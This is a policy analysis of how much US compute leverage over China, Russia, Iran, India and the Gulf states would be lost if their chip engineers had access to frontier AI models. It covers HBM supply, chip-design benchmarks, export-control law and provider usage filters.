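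China has some advantages in stacking logic. Its packaging industry is large, its memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers this way, and American export controls do not cover most of the bonding machines. Even so, Huawei intends to practise on phones for several years, and Epoch AI expects the first folded Ascend chip in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, on a much denser process.

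### Would more design labour raise output?

The Ascend 950PR is the best evidence that chip design can raise output when HBM is scarce. Huawei was mass-producing the chip, which probably uses no HBM, in the first quarter of 2026, when there was hardly any Chinese HBM. Because it has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, Huawei intends it for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the prompt and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. Huawei reserves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer token by token. If Epoch AI is right, this design decision accounts for half of the Ascend chips made in 2026.

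In the example at the start of this section, the country had 400,000 spare processors. Suppose its engineers design a version that uses ordinary memory, and each of these chips does half as much useful work as a normal one. The spare processors then add the equivalent of 200,000 accelerators, a gain of a third. Doubling the memory yield would have added 400,000 accelerators. The gain from the redesign also comes only once, because it uses up the spare processors.

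Huawei can also make more chips from a given supply of HBM. It lists the 950DT with either 144 or 96 gigabytes at the same memory speed, and choosing the smaller version would yield 50% more chips. Circuits that compress a model's stored data, like the one Verkor's agent designed, would make the smaller memory less of a handicap.

Agents could help a team design a custom memory interface, which needs a controller, a great deal of verification and a new package layout, and could let the team try more variants. But Huawei developed the 950PR before the best of today's agents existed, so it had enough skilled engineers to find this solution without them. China also does not seem to lack designs, if 15 chipmakers are already competing for SMIC's 7 nm wafers. A smaller designer with few engineers might gain more from a model than Huawei would, but it would also have less power to obtain wafers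 and memory.

Finishing a chip design sooner also doesn't secure the memory the chip needs. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei now expects the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of its original plan. The 960 is supposed to have twice the memory bandwidth of the 950, so it will need more or better memory just as the foreign stockpile runs out.

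For stacked chips, agents might save years of work on design software, heat simulation and dividing logic between layers. They could not remove the need for the production runs in which a factory learns to bond large dies reliably. A folded Ascend design ready in 2027 would probably still have to wait for those runs.

Design may matter more as memory becomes less scarce. Epoch AI splits the gap in computing power between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone into two factors: the supply of usable HBM and the computing power obtained from each gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times. Epoch AI expects the memory factor to fall to 11 by 2028 and the computing power factor to rise to 9, for a gap of about 100 times. Designers can try to reduce the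 second factor by pairing more processor silicon with each gigabyte.

If they doubled it, Huawei's output from Chinese memory in 2028 would rise from the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips to about 2 million, provided SMIC could supply twice as many working processor dies. Nvidia's output that year would be equivalent to nearly 100 million. Starting more memory wafers could raise Huawei's output considerably more. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei's output reaches the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100 chips.

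## What withholding frontier models would change

Withholding a frontier model deprives a chip programme only of the help it cannot get elsewhere. A Chinese team without GPT or Claude still has its own engineers, open-weight models and domestic design agents, and it may have indirect access to the American models. American models were well ahead on some hardware tasks in late 2026, but Chinese engineers have closed part of the gap with specialised tools.

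### Comparing access with the next-best option

The effect of access is a difference between two versions of the same programme:

effect of access = output with frontier models − output with the best alternative

The illustrative chip used earlier needs 24 months to reach tape-out without AI, and agents speed up 60 per cent of the work. If frontier models make that part four times faster, tape-out comes after 13.2 months, 10.8 months sooner. But if open-weight models make that part twice as fast, a team without access to frontier models reaches tape-out after 16.8 months, so withholding them delays the team by only 3.6 months. If open-weight models make that part three times faster, the delay is 1.2 months.

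A ban that was only partly effective would cause even less delay. In the first case, a team that could still send half of the relevant work to a frontier model would finish after 15 months, 1.8 months later than without the ban.

Test scores show roughly how far apart the models are, and on which tasks, but they do not convert directly into speed-ups like these.

### Open-weight models on hardware tasks

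The widest gap appears in a test of rebuilding circuits. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 18 open-source circuits, including four from AI accelerators. An agent could set a circuit's input pins and read its outputs, but could not inspect its internals. Within six hours it had to submit a netlist that gave the same outputs on every clock cycle. In half of the trials the pins had anonymous names, and in the other half the agent also received a short description of the circuit and each pin.

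Engineers face this problem when they have lost the design files for an old block, or when a supplier provides a block only as an encrypted simulation model. A sanctioned firm might use the same skill to replace blocks it can no longer license. The test also covers ordinary RTL work, because agents typically wrote RTL and then converted it to gates.

A second test, *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), comes from the Shanghai startup NovaSilicon. It has 40 layout tasks for analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals. An accelerator needs some analog circuits, for example to generate its clock. The agent had three hours per task. To be accepted, a layout had to obey the design rules, match the netlist, pass electrical simulation and have a reasonably compact shape.

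The table gives the share of attempts that fully succeeded in each test.

| System | Weights | Circuits rebuilt | Analog layouts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed, American | 42% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed, American | 39% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed, American | – | 62.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open, Chinese | 8% | – |
| Kimi K3 | Open, Chinese | – | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open, Chinese | 5% | 9.2% |
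| GLM-5.3 | Open, Chinese | 0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen4-Max | Closed, Chinese | 1% | – |
| Novara | NovaSilicon's own system, run locally | – | 72.5% |

The gap was just as wide on the four accelerator circuits. Gou and colleagues score a design from 0 to 1 or slightly above, where 1 means it works perfectly and matches the original in power, area and delay combined. With the descriptions, Astra averaged 0.66 on these circuits, Opus 0.47 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 0.09. In the trials with anonymous pins, Kimi's working designs typically took up 2.1 times the area of the original and used 3.3 times the power, while those from Opus took up 10 per cent more area and used 14 per cent more power.

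A recipient could run a weaker model many times and keep the best result, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Gou and colleagues ran every model three times on each task in each setting, giving 216 sets of three. In 63 sets, all three attempts scored zero. Of the 43 sets with at least one perfect design, 23 had three perfect designs. Ten times as many attempts would therefore produce far fewer than ten times as many working circuits.

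The scores are an uncertain measure of the gap because Astra ran in OpenAI's own coding tool and all the other models ran in Anthropic's, which may suit Opus better than its Chinese rivals. GLM-5.3 rebuilt no circuits but was the best open-weight model at analog layout, so a model's result on one test is a poor guide to its result on another.

In the layout test, the open-weight models fell further behind as circuits grew, which is a bad sign for work on a chip as large as an accelerator. They also used much of their three hours on small circuits. A recipient running them on its own cluster, as NovaSilicon did, could give them more time.

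Open-weight models improved quickly between versions. The share of layouts accepted rose from zero with GLM-5.2 to 35 per cent with GLM-5.3, and from zero with Kimi K2.6 to 20 per cent with Kimi K3. If that continues, withholding today's American models would delay a recipient until an open-weight model of similar ability appears, though American models would also have improved by then.

### What specialised tools add

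Novara, which did about as well as Astra, calls no outside model. NovaSilicon built it specifically for analog layout, and one task, an oscillator with a long resistor, shows what this adds. According to ifeng's *自研Agent两场实测均分超过GPT-6，NovaSilicon首提CDK，Fabless之后是Designless？* (2026), Astra tried to fold the resistor, but the folded version failed the check against the netlist, so it went back to a straight resistor and lined up everything else along it. All three of Astra's layouts worked in simulation, but they were about 209 micrometres long and less than 10 wide, which makes them very hard to fit beside other circuits. Novara's first attempt measured 34 by 42 micrometres.

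NovaSilicon also tested the placement of 99 large blocks on an industrial digital chip. Its local system averaged 57.97 out of 100 and Astra averaged 31.17, while an earlier layout by human engineers scored 91.88. These results call for some caution because NovaSilicon devised both the tests and the winning systems, and the second test used only one chip, with eight layouts from NovaSilicon's system and four from Astra.

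They do fit the earlier findings on layout scripts and mask correction, where open-weight models did well once engineers had supplied notes and tools. For China, then, the alternative to a frontier model is often an open-weight model inside a system built by experienced chip engineers. Russia and Iran have fewer such engineers and would find it harder to build such a system, so losing access to a frontier model would probably hurt them more on any given design task. But they also have much smaller chip industries in which to use one.

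The evidence on kernels separates the two kinds of model less clearly. Gao and colleagues developed CANN Bench partly because earlier benchmarks either treated Ascend as one platform among many or were tied to one method of training agents. DeepSeek's models have written good simple kernels for Ascend, but Huawei got its best results with a model it did not name.

Countries other than China also depend on Chinese laboratories continuing to publish their models' weights. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes that Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models, although the laboratories' leaders said they had felt no pressure to close their models. Under such restrictions, Russian or Iranian engineers would keep any models they had already downloaded but could lose access to newer ones.

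### American models directing Chinese ones

A team can also combine the two kinds of model. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes an example from October at the University of Tokyo, in which agents turned a very simple RISC-V processor into one that can start up to three instructions per cycle and run them out of order, as soon as their inputs are ready. For part of the work, a GPT model or Claude Opus 5.5 set tasks and reviewed results, while the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next wrote and analysed the RTL. A person set the goals, suggested major steps such as out-of-order execution and decided when to stop.

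The final processor ran on an FPGA at 130 MHz. It scored 5.61 per megahertz on CoreMark, a standard test for small processors, compared with a published 5.02 for NaxRiscv, an open-source design. The two scores come from different test conditions, and the processor used more than twice as much FPGA logic as NaxRiscv.

A change to the branch predictor, which guesses where a program will jump next, shows how the models divided the work. The change saved cycles in a test of 10 repetitions but used 10 per cent more over the full 8,000. Qwen rejected it after two runs on the FPGA, and the directing model asked for the cause. A Qwen agent found that the slowdown began at repetition 238, when another part of the processor got stuck on its most cautious setting and kept delaying memory reads. The directing model then requested a repair that could not get stuck, compared the options and chose one.

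For three of the later changes, the directing model issued 18 tasks and 24 reviews, while the workers ran 115 simulations and 40 FPGA builds, according to Itoh and Kadomoto's records. A recipient with very limited access could divide its work the same way, saving the frontier model for planning and diagnosis. A ban that blocked most but not all use might then have little effect. But Itoh and Kadomoto did not repeat the project with Qwen alone, so it doesn't show how much the American models added.

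### China's own design systems

China's best-known automated chip design predates today's agents. In 2023, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences generated a processor from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without using a language model to write RTL. In June 2025 the academy presented a system called QiMeng. TechNode's *China unveils world's first automated AI-based processor chip design system* (2025) reports that QiMeng had completed a 32-bit RISC-V processor with more than four million logic gates in five hours, and that the processor performed like an Intel 486, a chip from 1989. The researchers gave the same figures in 2023, so this appears to be the earlier processor.

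The five hours covered only the front-end design, before layout. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Unveils World’s First Fully Automated AI Chip Design System* (2025) says the chip has been through tape-out and mentions an upgraded successor, QiMeng No. 2. The academy also wants the system to produce supporting software, including fast kernels. Such software could be more useful to an accelerator programme than another small processor.

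Commercial tools have since moved to language-model agents. In March 2026 the Shanghai EDA firm UniVista released UDA 2.0, an agent that can write, verify, debug and optimise RTL on an engineer's instructions, according to Huanqiu's *国产数字EDA龙头发布首个EDA智能体工具,开启芯片设计智能体新时代* (2026). It runs on UniVista's own EDA software, so customers would not lose it in another round of American EDA controls. UniVista says that leading Chinese chip companies use the first version, which dates from February 2025.

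NovaSilicon, founded in May 2026, does design work for other companies. 新智元's *中国AI突破「造芯方法论」！Agent军团接管芯片设计全流程* (2026) reports that the company soon signed orders worth around ten million yuan. The company is now developing a link between chiplets, the separate dies that make up a larger chip. Multi-die accelerators such as the Ascend 950 need this general type of link.

Its founder makes a much stronger claim in the position paper *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (Li, 2026), predicting that autonomous AI will design chips "tens to hundreds of times faster" than a process with people in the loop. The paper offers no measurements to support this.

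The city of Beijing is backing such tools through its AI4Chip plan of August 2026. Levi Li of Digitimes reports that local authorities call it China's first dedicated policy of this kind, and that it also covers packaging and testing.

### What became four times faster

Reports in September 2026 that AI agents had made Chinese chip development four times faster trace back to a speech by Liu Weiping, chairman of the EDA firm Empyrean, at a chip industry exhibition. ITBear's *华大九天刘伟平：AI赋能EDA 开启芯片设计“人指挥智能体”新纪元* (2026) reports that Liu was describing display panel layout. Empyrean's Andes FPD software uses AI to generate these layouts automatically, and Liu said that it had cut four weeks of work to one.

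A display panel repeats a small pixel circuit millions of times across a sheet of glass, and its features are much larger than those on an advanced chip, so laying one out is a poor guide to laying out an accelerator. ITBear's account omits how many panels Empyrean timed and whether a language model did the work. PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026) reported, more carefully than some, that the time for a single task had fallen from four weeks to one.

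Even if the same saving applied to one four-week task in a 24-month chip project, tape-out would come at most three weeks earlier, or about 3 per cent. The speech also contained a forecast that agents could shorten the development of complex chips by more than 80 per cent. That would be a more than fivefold speed-up of the whole project, but Empyrean has not measured such a gain.

### Access despite the restrictions

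Some Chinese companies can buy American models legally through foreign subsidiaries. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, reports that OpenAI and Google both confirmed sales to Singapore-registered units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon has listed all three parent companies for alleged ties to the Chinese military, but the listing does not forbid such sales.

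In July 2026 Anthropic stepped up its efforts to detect unauthorised use of Claude, according to *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026). Ant Group and ByteDance had reportedly reached Claude indirectly, through overseas entities, cloud services and virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

Alibaba and Baidu both have businesses that design accelerators, so they could pass model access on to their chip engineers, but the confirmed sales do not show that they did. There is better evidence of use in smaller projects. NovaSilicon ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol through an API, which lets a customer's software call a model, but only to compare them with its own system. The Ascend version of vLLM and the X-ray mirror experiment at Zhejiang University both involved Claude.

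These cases are public because researchers and open-source programmers publish their work. A company designing a commercial accelerator has good reason to keep its tools secret, especially if its access breaks a provider's terms. Public documents therefore probably understate how much Chinese chip engineers use American models.

### Provider terms and government rules

Providers decide whom to serve mainly by location and ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia or Iran. In September 2025 Anthropic also excluded companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in such countries, wherever the customer operates. This would exclude a wholly owned Singapore unit of Alibaba, whereas OpenAI and Google do sell to such units. The common ban on using a provider's products to build competing AI models does not cover chip design.

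The US government can restrict a model directly, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Such a restriction covers every use of the model, including chip design, but those denied access can still look for the next-best model.

The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 requires licences for large-scale data-centre services to Chinese companies, but chip engineers may need very little computing power. The agents that tuned the X-ray mirrors and improved the synthesis program ABC, for example, each used at most a few thousand dollars' worth of model time. Unless Commerce also requires a licence for access to a model itself, the rule would miss most work of this kind.

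### Is chip advice an export?

American export rules also cover technology, which they define as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Sending China technology for developing an accelerator above certain performance thresholds generally requires a licence. The control applies only to information that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching those thresholds, and published information is exempt. A model's explanation of how a matrix engine works would be lawful because textbooks already contain that information. If a model designed a new matrix engine to lift a particular chip over the threshold, sending China the design might require a licence.

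It is less clear who would be exporting the design. In 2009 the US Commerce Department advised that a company renting out computing capacity does not export the data its customers produce using that capacity. An AI provider could argue that it also rents out a tool, and that the customer is the designer. The opposing argument is that the model composes the design on the provider's servers, which makes the provider more like an engineering consultancy. This argument is stronger when an agent works for 80 hours from a one-page brief than when it corrects a few lines of code.

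Huawei is a simpler case because it is on the Entity List. Almost any American technology or software sent to it, however basic, needs a licence, so only the dispute over who is exporting would remain.

A separate rule, in force since October 2022, restricts US persons, including American companies. Without a licence, they may not supply or service items, even foreign ones, that they know will be used to develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. Helping SMIC with a 7 nm etching recipe comes much closer to the prohibited activity than helping a firm that owns no factory with RTL. But the rule predates agents that do engineering work, and it does not settle whether a model's automatic answer counts as a service by the company that runs it.

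The rule also depends on what the provider knows. Under the regulations, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and companies may not deliberately avoid finding out. A provider that monitors its customers closely is more likely to discover a violation, and must then stop it. Commerce often revises these rules, so a provider would want written guidance before relying on any of these readings.

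### Could a provider recognise accelerator work?

A provider could easily classify some requests, such as tuning an Ascend kernel or debugging a file full of references to HBM, but much of the work on an accelerator looks like work on any other chip. Phone cameras and radios also contain arrays of multipliers, and every large chip needs memory controllers, clock networks and tests. An engineer can also disguise the work by renaming the signals, splitting the job among several accounts, or keeping the netlist in-house and sending the model only timing figures, much as one of the layout systems already does.

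The circuit-rebuilding test gives a rough idea of how hard recognition can be. When the pins had no meaningful names, agents identified the specific type of circuit in 183 of 324 trials, or 56 per cent. They always recognised one well-known cipher, and Opus once identified an attention accelerator. For a circuit based on Nvidia's NVDLA accelerator, however, no agent got closer than calling it a dot-product pipeline, which could belong in many kinds of chip. A provider would often see the RTL and the user's questions as well, so it should do better than these agents. But it would have to check very many conversations cheaply, while each agent had hours to study one circuit.

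Even an accurate filter would mostly flag lawful users if prohibited work is rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 chip-design sessions belong to a prohibited accelerator programme. A filter that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would flag 90 prohibited sessions and 4,995 lawful ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 flagged sessions would be prohibited.

Checking customers' identities would reduce false alarms, because a provider could ignore flags on firms it had already verified. The provider could also look for patterns over several months, such as an account that works on a matrix engine, then an HBM controller and then a driver for the same chip. A team that used the frontier model only for occasional advice, and open-weight models for the rest of the work, would leave much less of a pattern.

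### What a ban on chip work would cost

A ban that applied to every customer would hurt American chip designers most, since the United States has the largest accelerator industry and probably the best access to frontier models. Nvidia and Google could presumably negotiate exemptions, and OpenAI could use its own models. Startups and university groups would find it harder to get exemptions. The ban would also affect companies in India and the Gulf that can lawfully design chips with American software.

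If the filter blocked anything that resembled a matrix engine, engineers working on cameras, radar or hearing aids would lose help, as well as those designing accelerators. Verification would suffer particularly, because a model needs the details of a circuit to find the cause of a failure.

Limiting the ban to Chinese, Russian and Iranian customers would spare most of these users, and providers already have to check location and ownership. The narrower ban would still harm ordinary designers in those countries. A Chinese maker of washing-machine controllers, for example, can generally still buy American layout software, but the ban would stop it from asking an American model how to use it. The firm would probably turn to a Chinese agent instead, and its payments and bug reports would help improve the domestic tools that accelerator designers also use.

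## How much compute leverage would be lost

A supplier that gave a recipient's chip engineers access to its frontier models would usually lose little of its compute leverage in the short run. The loss would grow as the recipient came closer to meeting its own compute needs. Among sanctioned countries, only China makes enough accelerators for the loss to matter soon.

### From 80 units to 74

Suppose a recipient wants 100 units of compute and makes 20, so the supplier controls the other 80. If frontier models raise domestic output by 30 per cent, the recipient makes 26 and the supplier controls 74. The supplier has lost 6 of its 80 units, or 7.5 per cent.

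The 30 per cent is only an illustration, but a programme could reach it by combining smaller gains. For example, 10 per cent more working chips and 20 per cent better utilisation would give 32 per cent more usable compute. Only gains that the recipient could not have made without frontier access count against allowing it. If open-weight models alone would have raised output to 24 units, frontier access accounts for only the last 2.

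If domestic output doubles every year, a 30 per cent gain from the models puts the recipient about four and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Output growing at that rate takes log₂(1.3), or 0.38 years, to rise by 30 per cent.

The same 30 per cent costs the supplier more when the recipient already makes more.

| Made at home | After a 30% rise | Supplier controls, before and after | Leverage lost |
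|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 | 95, then 93.5 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 26 | 80, then 74 | 7.5% |
| 50 | 65 | 50, then 35 | 30% |
| 70 | 91 | 30, then 9 | 70% |

A small loss of leverage today can become large if the recipient's chip output grows faster than its needs. If its needs stay at 100 units and its output doubles every year, after two years it makes 80 units without the models and 104 with them, so with the models it no longer needs the supplier. If its needs also double every year, the supplier's share stays at 80 per cent without the models and 74 per cent with them.

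Models might also make output grow faster, instead of raising it once. If they cut the doubling time from 12 months to 10, output would be 30 per cent higher than without them after about 23 months and 52 per cent higher after three years. Faster growth would require continuing gains in wafers and memory, where the evidence that models help is weakest.

### When the supplier's chips improve too

American chip designers can use the same models. If a recipient wants compute mainly to keep up with rivals, its needs rise as those rivals get better accelerators. The next table shows the case where its needs rise in step with improvements in the supplier's chips, while its own output rises by 30 per cent.

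| Improvement in the supplier's chips | Compute wanted | Made at home | Supplier controls | Supplier's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 26 | 74 | 74% |
| 10% | 110 | 26 | 84 | 76% |
| 30% | 130 | 26 | 104 | 80% |
| 50% | 150 | 26 | 124 | 83% |

If both sides' chips improve by 30 per cent, the supplier has as much leverage as before, even if every doubling of compute is worth the same amount. An offer of 80 units of compute to a country with 20 of its own is worth 2.3 doublings. Once the country has 26, the same offer is worth about 2.0, but if the supplier's chips also improve by 30 per cent, it is worth 2.3 again.

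Some uses of compute do not require keeping up with rivals. A state that wants enough accelerators to run a fixed set of government or military systems does not need more of them when Nvidia's chips improve, so those improvements would restore none of the supplier's leverage.

The result also changes if, as CSIS argues, what matters is whether one laboratory can reach the scale of its American rivals. CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million accelerators at the end of 2025, 1.9 million of them domestic, against 14.3 million in the United States. If better kernels made the domestic chips 30 per cent more productive, the effect would be like adding 570,000 of them. That is roughly the number of chips, though not the performance, of one of the clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 GPUs that CSIS expected American laboratories to build next. But CSIS also expected a single frontier model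 to need millions of chips by 2030, so a gain that lets a laboratory match its rivals one year may not be enough in later years.

### Research at the frontier and behind it

A leading country and a country catching up benefit differently from faster research. The leader has to find new ideas, and these have become more expensive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures this for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It calculates an "effective number of researchers" by dividing the total relevant research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers.

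Between 1971 and 2014 the number of chip researchers rose 18-fold, while transistor counts kept doubling at about the same rate. Each researcher's contribution to growth therefore fell by 6.8 per cent a year, or by half every ten years. The estimated rise depends on which spending counts as chip research, and ranges from eightfold on the narrowest measure covering the whole group of firms to 26-fold on the broadest. A model that doubled every researcher's output would offset only about ten years of this decline.

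A follower can avoid much of this cost. It can read published work, hire experienced engineers and take finished chips apart, and it knows from the start which methods worked. A language model trained on the public literature is well suited to such work. But a follower can copy the leader only while it can use the same methods. TSMC moved to EUV lithography after its first 7 nm process, and China cannot buy the machines. Beyond that point, SMIC has to find out for itself how far older lithography will go, so it faces research costs like a leader's even though its chips are still behind.

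Adding many agents to the same problem may also help less than expected, because they duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues test a version of their calculation in which doubling the number of researchers multiplies the output of ideas by 2^0.75, or about 1.68. China's competing accelerator firms could duplicate work in a similar way if they all used the same models to solve the same design problems.

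In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) are more optimistic about chip research. They consider a future in which AI does all the thinking now done at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips would run more AI researchers, who would design still better chips. Whether this loop speeds up depends on r, the number of times chip technology doubles when cumulative research on it doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of the technology takes less time than the last.

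A self-described rough research note first estimates r at about 5 for all research inputs, then reduces it to 3 by assuming that people's thinking makes up 60 per cent of those inputs. It doubles this figure because better chips also allow more capable models, then lowers it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first. After a further allowance for physical limits, r is still expected to be well above 1. The note gives the chip technology loop roughly a 65 per cent chance of speeding up by itself.

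These estimates are consistent with the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. Chip research has needed ever more people, but transistor counts have still grown faster than research effort, at 35 per cent a year compared with 6.8 per cent. The ratio of the two growth rates is also about 5.

If r is 5, a country catching up needs only about 50 per cent more accumulated research to close an eightfold gap (three doublings), provided the leader stands still and the follower can build what it designs. But the leader has far more chips on which to run AI researchers, so if the loop does speed up, the leader should gain most and pull further ahead. The follower would catch up more easily if the leader ran into physical limits first.

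A recipient that uses American models does not have the whole loop at home, because its AI engineers run on the supplier's chips and the supplier can shut them off. The loop Davidson and colleagues describe for chip technology also leaves out building factories, which would need robots as well as AI researchers. In the near term, the recipient's factories limit its progress long before r does.

### China

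China has chip designers and factories, so it can use a model's help to make chips without anyone's permission. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a congressional committee that Chinese firms supplied 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, about half of that from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90 per cent. Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026. In September Huawei said its Ascend chips were now outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

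These shares make China look further along than the 20 units in the example, but they are shares of sales, not of the compute that Chinese laboratories want. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A 30 per cent rise would add 264,000, or about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year.

Stopping smuggling would probably protect more American leverage in the near term than keeping frontier models away from Huawei's engineers. Feith cites an independent estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, is about a third of all China's compute. Even the lowest figure is more than a 30 per cent rise in a year's production would add.

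The balance could change if Chinese output grows quickly. In Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026), an investment director cites market expectations that Huawei's monthly capacity for the Ascend 950 and 960 could rise from tens of thousands of chips to more than 100,000, and perhaps to several times that. This is a market rumour, and memory supply makes the higher figure hard to believe. But at 100,000 chips a month, a 30 per cent gain would add 360,000 Ascends a year.

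More Chinese chips could also weaken American leverage over other countries. Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) found only one foreign sale by mid-2025, a Malaysian plan for 3,000 Ascend chips that the government later retracted. An extra 264,000 H100 equivalents would far exceed that sale, though it is small compared with Nvidia's output. But Huawei has little to spare for export as long as Chinese laboratories are short of chips themselves.

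### Russia and Iran

Russia has experienced chip designers, but TSMC, which had made their Elbrus and Baikal processors, stopped supplying Russian customers after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Moscow firm Module had also designed a neural-network chip for manufacture abroad on a 28 nm process. In Russia, the chipmaker Mikron works at 90 nm and older nodes. In 2022 the government set a target of 28 nm production by 2030. Nvidia was using a 28 nm process for its graphics chips in 2015. By 2025 Russian engineers had built a lithography machine for 350 nm features and were planning one for 130 nm.

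Iran has engineers too, but no advanced chip factory. In March 2025 its officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform, which is software and depends on imported chips.

By this calculation, almost no leverage would be lost in either country, because their output is negligible and would remain so after a 30 per cent increase. If Russia wanted 100 units and made 0.1, even a tenfold increase in output would leave it needing 99 from abroad. An AI agent could help Russian engineers finish an accelerator design, but they would still need a foreign factory willing to make it. SMIC would be the obvious choice, but its advanced lines are full.

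Russia and Iran would gain more from better software for the foreign chips they already have than from domestic chips. They could also buy Huawei accelerators if China had enough to sell. American compute leverage over them therefore depends more on China's output than on their own chip programmes. Because Washington already denies them advanced chips, its remaining leverage is mostly the offer to restore access.

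### India and the Gulf states

India and the Gulf states can design an accelerator with American software and order it from TSMC. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in early 2025 that the country would have its own GPU within three to five years. The government's computing agency, C-DAC, has been designing a server processor for TSMC's 5 nm process. Tata and the Taiwanese firm PSMC planned a factory in Gujarat to make chips at 28 nm and older nodes, so an Indian GPU would have to be made abroad.

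The Gulf states have put most of their money into buying chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Saudi Arabia has also set up a semiconductor hub that aims to attract 50 chip design firms by 2030. Mubadala, an Emirati state fund, owns most of the contract chipmaker GlobalFoundries, but that company gave up its 7 nm process in 2018.

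An Indian or Saudi accelerator would reduce dependence on Nvidia but would do little to reduce dependence on the United States. Suppose a Gulf state wants 100 units and its own chip designs supply 20 of them, or 26 with an AI model's help. If TSMC makes all the chips and American rules can block their delivery, the United States still has leverage over all 100. Those rules cover chips made abroad with American technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of this control for advanced computing.

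Factories must also presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip when the designer ordering it lacks approved or authorised status (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*). Under a notice from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, designers have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status. Those that apply can count as authorised for 180 days in the meantime.

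The November rule left fewer ways around this presumption. Factories could previously process orders from third-country designers quickly by using an approved packaging company. ETNews reports that Washington sharply cut back this fast track to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies in other countries. A new design firm in the Gulf could therefore finish designing its first accelerator in nine months with an AI agent's help and then have to wait for permission to have it made.

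### Do the controls hold?

Those who think the controls are working cite Nvidia's growing lead over Huawei, whose 2026 output is at most a few per cent of Nvidia's. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* adds that SMIC's 5 nm-class process costs an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with about a third of the yield.

A better test is what China would have made without the controls. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the United States had not pressed the Netherlands to block the sale, and would probably have bought many more. With state funding, SMIC could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. Nobody can check this directly, but SMIC is still struggling without EUV, so it is plausible that the controls delayed it by years.

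Chinese laboratories are short of compute. Zhipu AI capped new daily sign-ups for its coding service at 20 per cent of their earlier level when demand overwhelmed its servers, according to Asia Society. *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises reporting that the vast majority of the Nvidia chips available to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, were in data centres outside China.

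The main evidence against this position is that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. Parekh reports that DeepSeek's researchers put the gap at about three to six months in October 2026, although they thought it could grow to nine if Chinese laboratories could no longer train on the outputs of American models. The controls can therefore hold back chips much more than they hold back models. This weakens their leverage, because a state that can do well with limited compute will concede less in exchange for more compute.

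### Does denial speed up self-sufficiency?

People who argue that the controls have backfired usually cite Chinese firms' rising share of their home market. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* puts that share at below 10 per cent in 2020 and 41 per cent in 2025. Chan argues that two rounds of American restrictions turned a long-standing ambition into a national priority. The first cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept EUV machines out of China, and the second, in 2022 and 2023, restricted AI chips and chipmaking tools. Chan concludes that the controls slow Chinese AI now but may speed up Chinese chip development in the longer run.

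The latest restrictions seem to have had the same effect on demand. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, leading Chinese model developers indicated that they would switch faster to chips from Huawei and Alibaba, according to a brokerage report cited by Yicai Global. Shares in several Chinese chip suppliers rose by their daily limit of 20 per cent.

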